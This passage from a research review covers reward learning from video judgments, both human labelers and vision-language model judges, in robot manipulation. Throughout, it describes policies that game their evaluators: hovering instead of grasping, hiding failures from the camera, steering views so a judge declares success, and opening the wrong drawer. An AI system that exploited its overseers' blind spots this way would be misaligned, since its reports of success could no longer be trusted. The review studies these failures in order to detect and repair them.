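No known experiment has varied the length of clips shown to human labelers and measured how often they were fooled. Christiano and colleagues give no figures to support their remarks about length, and Knox and colleagues varied length only for simulated labelers. The effect of length on how often people are fooled therefore has to be inferred, and it depends on whether the missing evidence ever appears on screen.

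| Behavior that looks like success | What more time could show | Does a longer clip help? |
|---|---|---|
| The hand hovers in front of the object and then rises | The object stays on the table | Yes, if the clip includes the rise |
| The fingers hold the object by its edge | The object slips as the robot carries it | Yes, if the clip includes the slip |
| The robot knocks something over before a good grasp | The earlier accident | Yes, if the clip starts early enough |
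| The arm hides the object from start to finish | Nothing new about the object | No |
| The motors strain much harder than they need to | Nothing, because force is invisible | No |

Lifting is a good test of a grasp. In the earlier example, a hand hovers 10 cm in front of a ball that is one meter from the camera. If the hand rises by 5 cm, it moves up 44 pixels in the image while the ball stays still. In a real grasp, the ball would also rise, by 40 pixels. A labeler should notice the difference within about a second.

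But the clip has to include that second. Suppose a hand spends ten seconds at the ball and lifts only during the last two, and a labeler needs to see one second of the lift. A randomly chosen 1.5-second clip shows enough of the lift about 12% of the time. Extending the clip to 4 seconds raises this only to 17%.

In the earlier grasping example, a real grasp is worth 10 points, attempts succeed 60% of the time, and a labeler who hasn't seen a lift values what looks like a grasp at 8. Seeing whether the object lifts raises the value of a real grasp to 10 and lowers the value of a hover to 0. With 4-second clips, hovering still has a higher average value than real attempts, 6.7 compared with 5.0. Real attempts have the higher average only when more than about 35% of the clips show whether the object lifts, which requires clips of just over 7 seconds.

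At the labeling speed of the 2017 experiments, 700 comparisons of 7-second clips would take about three and a half hours instead of 47 minutes. Keeping the clips at 1.5 seconds and taking more of them from the end of an attempt would add no viewing time. If at least 35% of the clips showed the lift, the calculation would favor honest attempts. The remaining clips could still show how the robot reaches for the ball.

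Both remedies depend on the robot trying to lift the ball. A robot that loses reward whenever it lifts an empty hand may learn to stay still, and then even a long clip shows only a hand resting near a ball. Labelers can mark this down if they know that the task is to pick the ball up. If they think the task is only to grasp it, they could still accept a motionless hand.

Longer clips also give the reward model less precise information. If a labeler rejects a 7-second clip because the ball stayed on the table, the rejection counts against everything in the clip, including a good approach to the ball. Knox and colleagues suspect a similar trade-off, in which longer clips cover more behavior but make it harder to assign credit within them.

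If the arm hides the ball throughout, a longer clip doesn't correct the mistake. The formula from Assmus and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes labelers are right about everything inside the clip and wrong only about what follows. Suppose a labeler gives one point for each second that the hand seems to hold the ball. They will overvalue a 1.5-second clip by 1.5 points and a 7-second clip by 7. In both cases, the learned reward is too high by one point per second.

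If something blocks the view of the ball for 7 seconds, the labeler may become suspicious and answer "can't tell", whereas they might not notice the ball's absence in a shorter clip. But the 2017 system discards those answers, so the labeler's suspicion wouldn't affect the reward model.

Researchers could test these predictions in a simulator by cutting the same attempts into clips of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 seconds and giving each group of labelers the same total time. The physics engine would record which grasps were real. If the reasoning here is right, longer clips should reduce mistakes about hands that rise without the ball, but not about balls that stay hidden. Another group could watch 1.5-second clips from the end of each attempt, to test whether which moment is shown matters more than clip length.

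## What labelers are told and which answers they may give

A labeler who suspects that the robot's arm is hiding a failure can respond only by choosing one of the four answers. The instructions influence that choice, and the way the system counts the answer determines whether it affects the robot's reward. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published the full instructions they gave their contractors, which show how they dealt with clips that leave something out.

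### The 2017 instructions

In every task, contractors picked the clip "in which better things happen". A short guide explained what counted as better. For the one-legged hopper, it was moving its center to the right, and if two robots did this about equally well, the one with the higher center won.

Contractors had to judge each clip only by what they saw in it. This rule fits the reward model's assumption that people judge a clip by adding up what happens in it, and it discourages labelers from crediting a robot hand with a lift they only expect. But someone who sees fingers appear to close around a ball will think they saw a grasp, so a hand that only hovers can still earn approval. The rule also keeps labelers from marking down a car that is about to hit a wall.

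For the Atari games, contractors also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including whether it had more lives left or had reached a later level. Without this rule, labelers might favor an agent for its earlier successes, and the reward model would then reward whatever the agent happened to be doing in the clip. The drawback is that labelers must also ignore traces of earlier mistakes. A labeler who applied the rule to a robot would have to overlook a glass lying on its side if the robot had knocked it over before the clip began.

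Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. This takes little time compared with hours of labeling, and it should reduce mistakes that come from misunderstanding the task. A similar exercise for the robot hand would let labelers steer it and then look at the scene from the side. They would learn how easily a hovering hand can appear to grasp an object, but they still couldn't tell which clips showed a real grasp.

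Under the Atari instructions, contractors were also supposed to avoid answering "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. This rule saves time. If labelers gave that answer to 20% of pairs, they would have to judge 6,875 pairs to produce 5,500 usable comparisons, which would take about an hour and a half longer at four seconds each. But the rule also encourages labelers to guess when they are unsure, and they will usually guess in favor of a clip that looks convincing.

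One instruction seems to have worked better than the true reward. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, contractors looked first at whether the robot was standing upright and used its speed to the right only as a tiebreaker. Their answers clearly beat synthetic ones computed from the true reward. On the other robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. Christiano and colleagues think the upright rule helped because it rewarded a useful step toward running. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

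They report no experiment without the upright rule, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Standing is a good thing to reward because the robot must stand to run, and anyone can see whether it is standing. With a single camera, the rule "Prefer the hand that is closer to the ball" would reward hovering, even though it sounds just as sensible.

### How the system counts a doubtful answer

Contractors were told to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if a clip was hard to understand or evaluate. The system counts a tie as half a vote for each clip but discards "can't tell" answers.

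Suppose 100 labelers compare a hovering hand with a visible miss, and 40 of them suspect that the hand isn't holding anything. Of the other 60, 54 choose the hover and 6 choose the miss. The result of the Bradley–Terry formula then depends on what the 40 doubtful labelers do.

| What the 40 doubtful labelers do | Votes for hover and miss | Reward advantage of hovering |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "can't tell" | 54 to 6 | 2.2 |
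| Go by appearance, like everyone else | 90 to 10 | 2.2 |
| Answer "tie" | 74 to 26 | 1.0 |

When labelers answer "can't tell", their doubts have no effect on training. The agent is therefore not directly penalized for hiding the outcome, because only answers from labelers who believed what they saw count.

However, "tie" is not always the safer answer. Suppose the same labelers compare a hover with a real grasp, and only 20 of them notice the difference and choose the grasp. If the other 80 answer "tie", the vote is 60 to 40 and the grasp's advantage is only 0.4. If they answer "can't tell", the only votes left are the 20 for the grasp. The 2017 wording would lead them to choose "tie", since the two clips look about the same to them.

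If every answer about some behavior is discarded, the reward model has to extrapolate from other behaviors and could rate that behavior too high or too low. The three reward models may also disagree about it, and the system would then keep choosing pairs that nobody can judge. Christiano and colleagues don't report how many "can't tell" answers they received, so it is unclear how much either effect mattered.

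Some later methods use these answers. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to place clips close together when labelers call them too similar to compare and far apart when labelers clearly prefer one, then uses it to choose new pairs that should be easy to tell apart. In a simulated drawer-opening task, where a program acted as the labeler and skipped many close pairs, the robot succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard reward model. Choosing easy pairs saves labelers effort, but it could hide cases where the robot's hand hovers instead of grasping. If labelers say that a hover and a grasp are too similar to compare, the method will tend to stop choosing such pairs, even though these most need another camera angle.

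Simulated labelers may also skip comparisons for reasons that don't test this problem. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), the simulated labeler skips a pair when both clips have low returns. Its design follows B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark that imitates human labeling errors. A method that performs well with such a labeler can learn from incomplete data, but this doesn't show how well it would perform if success and failure looked the same.

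### Rules for missing evidence

The 2017 instructions also contain exceptions in which a labeler who can't see everything still has to give a usable answer.

| What the clip leaves out | What the labeler should do |
|---|---|
| The pole is off the screen, but the other clip shows one that hasn't fallen | Choose the clip with the visible pole |
| The game character may be dying in one of the frames | Treat the clip as definitely bad |
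| The game character died before the clip started | Treat the clip as average play |
| Anything else that makes the clip hard to evaluate | Answer "can't tell" |

Under the pendulum rule in the first row, a policy loses reward by moving the pole off the screen. The reward model receives the cart's position, so it can learn to score a pole balanced in view above one far off to the side, and it will do so even if the pole off to the side is perfectly balanced. The rule doesn't cover a fallen pole paired with an unseen one, so labelers would probably answer "can't tell", and the policy would lose no more reward by going off the screen than by failing in full view.

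A rule like this is harder to write for the robot hand, because nothing seems to be missing from a clip of a hover. Telling labelers to be suspicious of hidden outcomes would help only those who realize something is hidden. A better rule would name a sign of success that everyone can check, such as "count a grasp only if the object moves with the hand". The 60 labelers who had no doubts would then also have to rate a motionless hover and a visible miss as a tie.

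Instructions can't give labelers information that the camera didn't record, but they do determine whether labelers count a clip that looks like a grasp as good or bad, and so whether the robot gains anything by producing one. Treating every doubtful clip as a failure helps only if a robot that has really grasped the ball can do something visible that a hovering robot can't. Otherwise, the rule also removes the reward for real grasps.

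### The cost of a strict rule

Under a strict rule, labelers treat a hand at the ball as a miss unless the ball visibly moves with it. In the earlier example, where a real grasp is worth 10 and attempts succeed 60% of the time, this rule reduces the apparent return of always hovering to 0. The drawback is that a real grasp that doesn't visibly move the ball also has an apparent return of 0, so the robot has to show the labeler that it has the ball, for example by lifting it toward the camera.

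Suppose the extra time and effort lower the value of a grasp from 10 to 8. The robot's true return is then 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, compared with 6 for plain grasping. The robot gives up 1.2 points to convince the labeler, which is called overjustification.

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on what the robot would have learned without it. If h is the chance that training without the rule ends in hovering, the expected true return without it is 6 × (1 − h), which is below the 4.8 expected with the rule when h is above 20%. This threshold equals the fraction of a grasp's value that the robot loses by showing the ball, so a quick display that loses 2% would be worth requiring even if the chance of hovering were only 3%. The success rate doesn't affect the threshold, as long as showing the ball doesn't cause more failures.

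The threshold is lower if a false success does damage. If hovering had a true value of −10, perhaps because another machine relies on the robot having the ball, the rule would be worthwhile when h is above 7.5%. The rule is harder to justify when researchers can cheaply add a side camera, which would expose hovering without making the robot do extra work.

Labelers could give a doubtful grasp partial credit of a points. Always hovering would then have an apparent return of a, and trying to grasp and show the ball would have one of 4.8. The rule works if a is below 4.8, so half credit, or 5 points, would be slightly too much. With a success rate of 10%, a would have to be below 0.8. Treating doubtful grasps as failures is simpler than explaining such a threshold to labelers, and it works at any success rate above zero.

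However, a strict rule can make it harder for the robot to start learning. If 1% of early clips contain a real grasp and one in ten of those shows it clearly, labelers would see about one clear success per thousand clips. The 700 comparisons used for the 2017 robots contain 1,400 clips, so labelers would see only one or two clear successes. Starting from human demonstrations that include the lift would help.

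Some video evaluations use the opposite rule. *LabInstruct* (2026) had four people check each generated video of a laboratory procedure against a list of questions. They had to rely on visible evidence and could not assume that a step was correct because the result looked plausible. But they also could not answer "no" only because they had not seen an event. That rule makes sense for a benchmark, where a step may be out of view by chance, but in reinforcement learning an agent could learn to keep its failures out of view.

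### How far instructions can move people's judgments

A strict rule works only if people follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiments, described in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to make people's answers fit the formula that a learning algorithm assumes, not to make people harder to fool. Their participants first learned the rewards of the delivery-van game that Knox and colleagues had used, then compared short clips from it. Nothing important is hidden in this game.

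The researchers wanted some groups to judge clips by partial return, the reward earned within the clip, and others by regret, the shortfall from the best possible actions. They tried three ways of influencing them:

- **Showing the quantity.** Participants saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without any instruction to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the quantity and practiced on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them. Their later questions asked for it directly, as in "which path has the highest score so far?"
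- **Changing the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows the share of answers that matched the intended rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
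|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, then judging another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All the increases were statistically significant, but the two small decreases were not. In a further test with chance events in the game, new questions produced no significant shift toward the intended rules.

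The question about immediate outcomes is the closest here to the 2017 rule about judging only witnessed events. It raised agreement by about ten percentage points, but more than a third of the answers still didn't match. If the 2017 contractors responded similarly, many of their answers probably reflected what they expected to happen after the clip.

Training had a larger effect, although it isn't clear how much of this came from the training rather than the more direct question. People were also willing to apply a rule they had reservations about. Participants rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, and their average was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. This suggests that labelers might follow a strict rule even though it would sometimes require them to reject a grasp they believe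 is real.

Even after training, about a quarter of the answers didn't match the rule. If a quarter of labelers ignored a strict rule about grasping and went by appearance, hovering would have a learned advantage of about 0.4 over a visible miss, instead of 2.2. A clearly shown grasp would beat a hover by about 1.9 and a miss by about 2.4. Trying to grasp and show the ball would then earn more than hovering if more than 17% of attempts succeeded. This assumes that people follow a rule about grasping as well as they followed one about a van, which nobody has tested.

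The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip with the worst possible ending. They removed 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the one about questions. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the partial-return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. With nine or ten people left per group, a few individuals could noticeably change the results.

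Making people's answers fit the formula didn't always improve the learned reward either. The reward function learned from people trained to use partial return performed worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the partial-return formula, which can't always recover the right reward function even from answers that fit it.

Training also made people more decisive. The control group answered "can't tell" in 27 of 500 comparisons, while people trained on partial return did so 3 times and people trained on regret 9 times. This is an improvement when labelers can see everything in the game, but if the outcome is hidden, the same confidence could make their labels worse unless the training also covered what to do when evidence is missing.

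Showing people the right quantity requires knowing the true reward, so it isn't practical for most real tasks. But in a simulator, researchers could show the distance between the fingers and the ball. The distance is a fact about the scene, and labelers would still decide how much it matters.

People may not always defer to a number, though. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers each clip's total reward as a guide for close decisions and asked them to avoid calling clips equal. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened overall. A measured gap of 10 cm might persuade labelers more than an unexplained total, since they could see from it why the picture is misleading.

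### Asking how sure labelers are, and showing them more

Letting labelers report how much doubt they have, instead of only "can't tell", might help the system find misleading clips. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the paper's authors rated how well simulated robots had completed their tasks and gave their confidence on a three-point scale. They could also flag a clip as impossible to judge. They produced 300 usable ratings of 257 clips and flagged another 13.

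On simple tabletop tasks, the experts' ratings closely followed the benchmark's own scores, with a rank correlation of 0.78. On tasks where a robot helps a patient, for example by scratching an itch, the correlation was only 0.36, and the average rating was 0.45 compared with a benchmark average of 0.24. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because the benchmark measures how much of the time the tool is in proper contact. Still, the problem is much like the hovering hand, and it occurred even though the raters were experts and could decline to judge.

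Labelers' confidence was not a good guide to which ratings were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, high-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark by 0.19 on average, medium-confidence ratings by 0.32 and low-confidence ratings by 0.27. With so few ratings, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support checking only the clips that labelers feel least sure about. A labeler who is completely fooled also has no reason to report low confidence.

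Asking labelers why they can't decide may be more useful. *TasteRoute* (2026), which collects preferences between generated videos, offers "no preference" and "cannot judge" as separate answers. Labelers who choose "cannot judge" then give a reason, such as a playback problem or an unclear prompt. An interface for comparing robot clips could add the reason "I can't see whether it worked" and show another view to labelers who choose it.

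Researchers could also divide the comparison into several questions. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare two robot videos on several criteria and can call the videos equal on any criterion. For some tasks, they write the criteria themselves. Collecting several judgments on the same pair made each one about 1.85 times faster to obtain. If labelers judged separately whether the robot holds the object and whether its movement looks good, they could credit a smooth hover for its movement without having to count it as a grasp. They would still need a rule for what to answer when they can't see whether the robot is holding the object.

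None of these studies let labelers request more footage during a comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* came closest: people inspecting the clips found camera views that hid the outcome, and the researchers rendered those clips again. A button would let labelers request a second view while comparing clips. If they used it for one comparison in ten and took four extra seconds each time, 700 comparisons would take about 51 minutes instead of 47.

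Labelers would press the button only when they suspected something, so the system should also show a second view for some comparisons chosen at random. Doing this for another 10% of comparisons would add about five minutes. If labelers answered both before and after seeing the second view, researchers could also measure how often they had been misled by the first.

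## When a video model judges in the labeler's place

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of their agents' behavior. Robotics researchers now often use a vision-language model instead, which takes a video of an attempt and the instruction and returns a score that serves as the reward. The model can score every attempt, whereas the 2017 labelers saw less than 1% of what the agents did. But its scores, like the labelers' choices, are based on video, so a policy could earn high scores for behavior that only looks right.

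Several 2026 studies tested this and, unlike OpenAI's post about the robot hand, measured true success separately from the judge's scores, usually with a simulator's physics engine. This lets researchers count the judge's mistakes and see whether training makes them more common.

### Forty tasks learned from a model's scores

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) had robots learn 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a can, with a model's scores as the only reward. Six of the tasks used a real robot arm and the rest ran in simulators. Each robot started with random movements and got no demonstrations. The researchers compared existing models with their own judge, SOLE-R1, which writes down what has changed in the video and then estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100.

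With SOLE-R1 as the judge, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 they did so on 7 tasks, and with Gemini on 5. Most specialized reward models, which give a score without written reasoning, led to almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks.

A robot can fail to learn because the judge's scores are too flat or noisy to guide it, or because they reward the wrong behavior. To tell these apart, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success, the judge's highest progress score, with true success, the highest true reward the robot reached. When robots trained on SOLE-R1's scores failed, both were usually low. When those trained on scores from GPT-5 or Gemini failed, perceived success was often high while true success stayed near zero, because the policies had raised their scores without doing the task.

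The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main error.

| Main error by the judge | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact or a latch opening | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not resolve an object's state in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for closeness or alignment | 15% | 18% | 20% |
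| Reported a success that the video contradicts | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The first three errors recur with every judge, but invented successes are by far the most common error for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Schroeder and colleagues describe a judge mistaking a hidden object for a lifted one, or a nearby gripper for a grasp. These errors closely resemble what OpenAI described in 2017. Schroeder and colleagues also report that policies learned to put the camera or the objects where the judge would declare success. The camera is mounted on the robot's wrist, so the policy moves it by moving the arm.

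SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores when a view was incomplete. This can make it harder for a robot to start learning, as can a strict rule for human labelers.

Its caution seems to come partly from its training data. For simulated videos, the researchers added random actions to expert demonstrations and calculated progress from the true distances between the gripper, the object and the goal. A gripper that stopped short of the object therefore got a lower label even if it looked right on screen. When they trained a version without these failed attempts, using only expert videos and reversed footage, policies exploited it much more by hovering near objects, lining up with them, or hiding the failure from the camera.

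### False successes on a real robot

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) shows similar mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, which scored finished attempts from 1 to 5. In one video, the robot was supposed to pull out a drawer but missed the handle, and the drawer stayed closed. The model gave that attempt a 5, and did the same for a robot that was apparently still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put it. An attempt that did open the drawer got only a 2.

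When the researchers asked the model to describe the video with the closed drawer, it correctly listed the objects on the table. It then described fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box, neither of which the video clearly shows. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

They then trained a real robot arm on these two tasks with rewards from a person, Gemini, or RoboReward 8B, a judge they had trained on 45,000 scored examples. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

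| Source of the reward | Toy on the towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person was the best judge on both tasks, but led RoboReward 8B by only five trials on one task and two on the other. The comparison is slightly uneven because the person rewarded only success, while the models could give partial credit.

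### How well judges did in later tests

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Models did very well when an object's movement revealed the outcome, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts.

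The models also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. More reasoning did not correct this and often accompanied wrong answers. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by about two percentage points. RoboReward 8B, which ranked first of 22 models on its developers' benchmark, scored 0.62 here, below GPT-4o at 0.69, so a judge's rank depends heavily on the test. The test did not include the flagship models of late 2026, which may do better.

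A November 2026 survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The researchers labeled whether each camera view was sufficient to judge the task. The strongest judges ranked finished attempts well enough to select or filter them. But scores given during an attempt tracked how far along it was more closely than whether the robot had achieved anything. A labeler in 2017 could answer "can't tell", but no judge signaled when the decisive view was missing.

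A judge's mistakes are more serious when they affect which behavior continues. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a case from SEAR, a benchmark in which coding agents practice on simulated robot tasks. An automated verifier declared 699 attempts successful, but 91% of them were not. The survey also covers an experiment in which judges read a log alongside clips of a robot losing progress. Adding a false report of progress to the log raised the rate of wrong verdicts by 10 to 35 percentage points compared with adding a neutral line. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect.

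### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed study of how a judge's mistakes affect training. The researchers instructed a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer ended less than 54 mm open and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

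The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded 17.2% of the time. The researchers trained it further on scores from Robometer, a model made to judge robot videos. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt and returned a probability of success. For comparison, they also trained the starting policy on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They ran each kind of training five times and tested every resulting policy from the same 512 starting conditions. Neither Robometer nor the policy had access to the simulator's record of which drawer had moved.

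Training with Robometer as the judge raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. Three more runs of each kind confirmed the difference. RoboReward 8B had the same effect as Robometer, so the problem was not specific to Robometer.

The researchers then ran some of the policies on a real robot arm without further training. They ran 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each kind of training.

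| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simulator's signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the simulator's signal. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so there is a clear increase, but its size is uncertain.

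### Why a failure can spread without outscoring success

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that raises the average reward but penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting behavior. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this rule is

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A large β means weak optimization, and exp(reward / β) is then close to 1 + reward / β. If a behavior makes up a share p of all attempts and has an average reward r, and the average over all attempts is m, its new share is approximately

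p × (1 + r/β) / (1 + m/β) ≈ p × [1 + (r − m)/β]

The share grows if r is greater than m. A failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the average of the attempts it can replace.

Before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.29 above the overall average, so with β = 10 their share rises from 14.1% to 14.1% × (1 + 0.29/10), or 14.5%. The share of successes rises from 17.2% to 17.7%. The other failures, in which the robot mostly accomplished little, averaged about 0.18, so they become rarer. Even if wrong-drawer failures had averaged 0.40, the overall average would have been 0.29, and they would still have become more common.

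Stronger optimization changes the balance. The following calculation uses the full formula and assumes that every attempt gets the average score for its kind.

| β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.11 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 0% |

The overall average rises as the low-scoring failures disappear, but it passes 0.61 only when they are down to about 4% of attempts. By then, wrong-drawer failures have more than doubled, and they decline from that point on.

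Real scores vary within each group, and the highest scores matter most under strong optimization. In a second study with a different starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest opened the wrong drawer. In another experiment, the researchers kept the robot's network fixed and trained only a simple selector that chose among 24 ways of starting it. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

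The formula accounts only for changes in how often existing behaviors occur, while real training can also produce new ones. Its estimates for the main drawer experiment were still fairly close. Using the individual scores from before training and the size of the reward gain, Luo and colleagues calculated increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-drawer failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2.

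Which attempts a failure can replace depends on the task. The researchers also had the robot stack a bright red cube on a block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the right cube. The scores to compare are therefore those for wrong and correct stacks. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When the decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would spread. They rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the cubes were swapped, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would not spread, and training eliminated them.

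The same rule suggests why a hovering hand could spread early in training. Suppose that 90% of attempts are visible misses that score 0, while 9% are hovers and 1% are real grasps, both of which score 8. The average score is 0.8, so hovers and grasps, which score above it, both become more common. They grow at the same rate because their scores are equal, so there are still nine hovers for every grasp.

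### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Developers often trust a judge if it separates successes from failures and if the robot's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both tests in the drawer experiment.

A common measure of separation is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 means no separation. For the starting policy's attempts, this was 0.85. But only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer. The probability was 0.54 for those and 0.91 for the others, and the overall figure is their weighted average:

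0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76. The many attempts in which the robot accomplished little are easy to recognize, so including them in the figure hides the errors that matter most for training.

The success rate is misleading for a different reason. It rose from 17% to 27%, so anyone who tracked only that number would have concluded that training was working. Meanwhile, the share of failures involving the wrong drawer doubled to about a third.

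Lee and colleagues found that judges with smaller average errors led to better policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that a judge's accuracy on recorded attempts is a useful guide to how well it will work in training. The drawer results suggest a limit to this, because RoboReward 8B had the smallest average error on their benchmark yet gave wrong-drawer failures and successes the same average score, 0.95.

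### A check before training and a way to repair the reward

Since the rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, developers can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each one as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all of them with the judge.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they can replace. If it is higher, expect them to spread.

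Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training.

The check requires knowing which failure to look for and having labels that don't share the judge's weakness. A person can tell from a video which drawer opened, but labels for a hovering hand would have to come from another view or from the physics engine.

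When the check predicts a problem, training more gently only delays it. Luo and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt under the instruction "open the top drawer" and subtracting that score from the attempt's score under the real instruction. Failures that opened the wrong drawer then ranked above successes more often than before.

They solved this by changing the frames. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's record of it, moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to where it had started, and rendered the frames again. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed. Robometer then scored these frames with the original instruction.

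| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score they must exceed | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, original frames | 0.61 | 0.32 (all attempts) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered frames | 0.19 | 0.27 (all attempts) | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, original frames | 0.67 | 0.55 (correct stacks) | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered frames | 0.01 | 0.55 (correct stacks) | 20% → 0% |

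The stacking rows are for the placement in which Robometer favored the decoy's position. The re-rendered reward raised success there from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, it did about as well as the simulator's own signal, without labels. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

Two control experiments help explain why the repair works. When the researchers re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still spread. When they gave no reward to any attempt that moved an unnamed object by more than 1 mm, successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all of the starting policy's successes had also nudged another drawer, so they went unrewarded too.

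The repair requires a simulator that can restore each moment of an attempt, but the resulting policy can run on a real robot. The repair would not have helped with OpenAI's hand, because the hand hovered in front of the object it was supposed to grasp and no other object had to move. An equivalent repair for the hand would be to render each attempt again from the side.

### How the wrong drawer differs from the hovering hand

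In the drawer task, the failure was visible in the video. To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues had it rescore 3,584 attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to nearly zero, so Robometer could distinguish between kinds of tasks. With "open the top drawer", attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those in which it opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer had not connected the words "middle" and "top" with the right drawers. Luo and colleagues suggest training judges on more examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

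A human labeler would rarely make this mistake, and a better judge could avoid it with the same eight frames. But even a better judge might need different frames to judge the hovering hand correctly.

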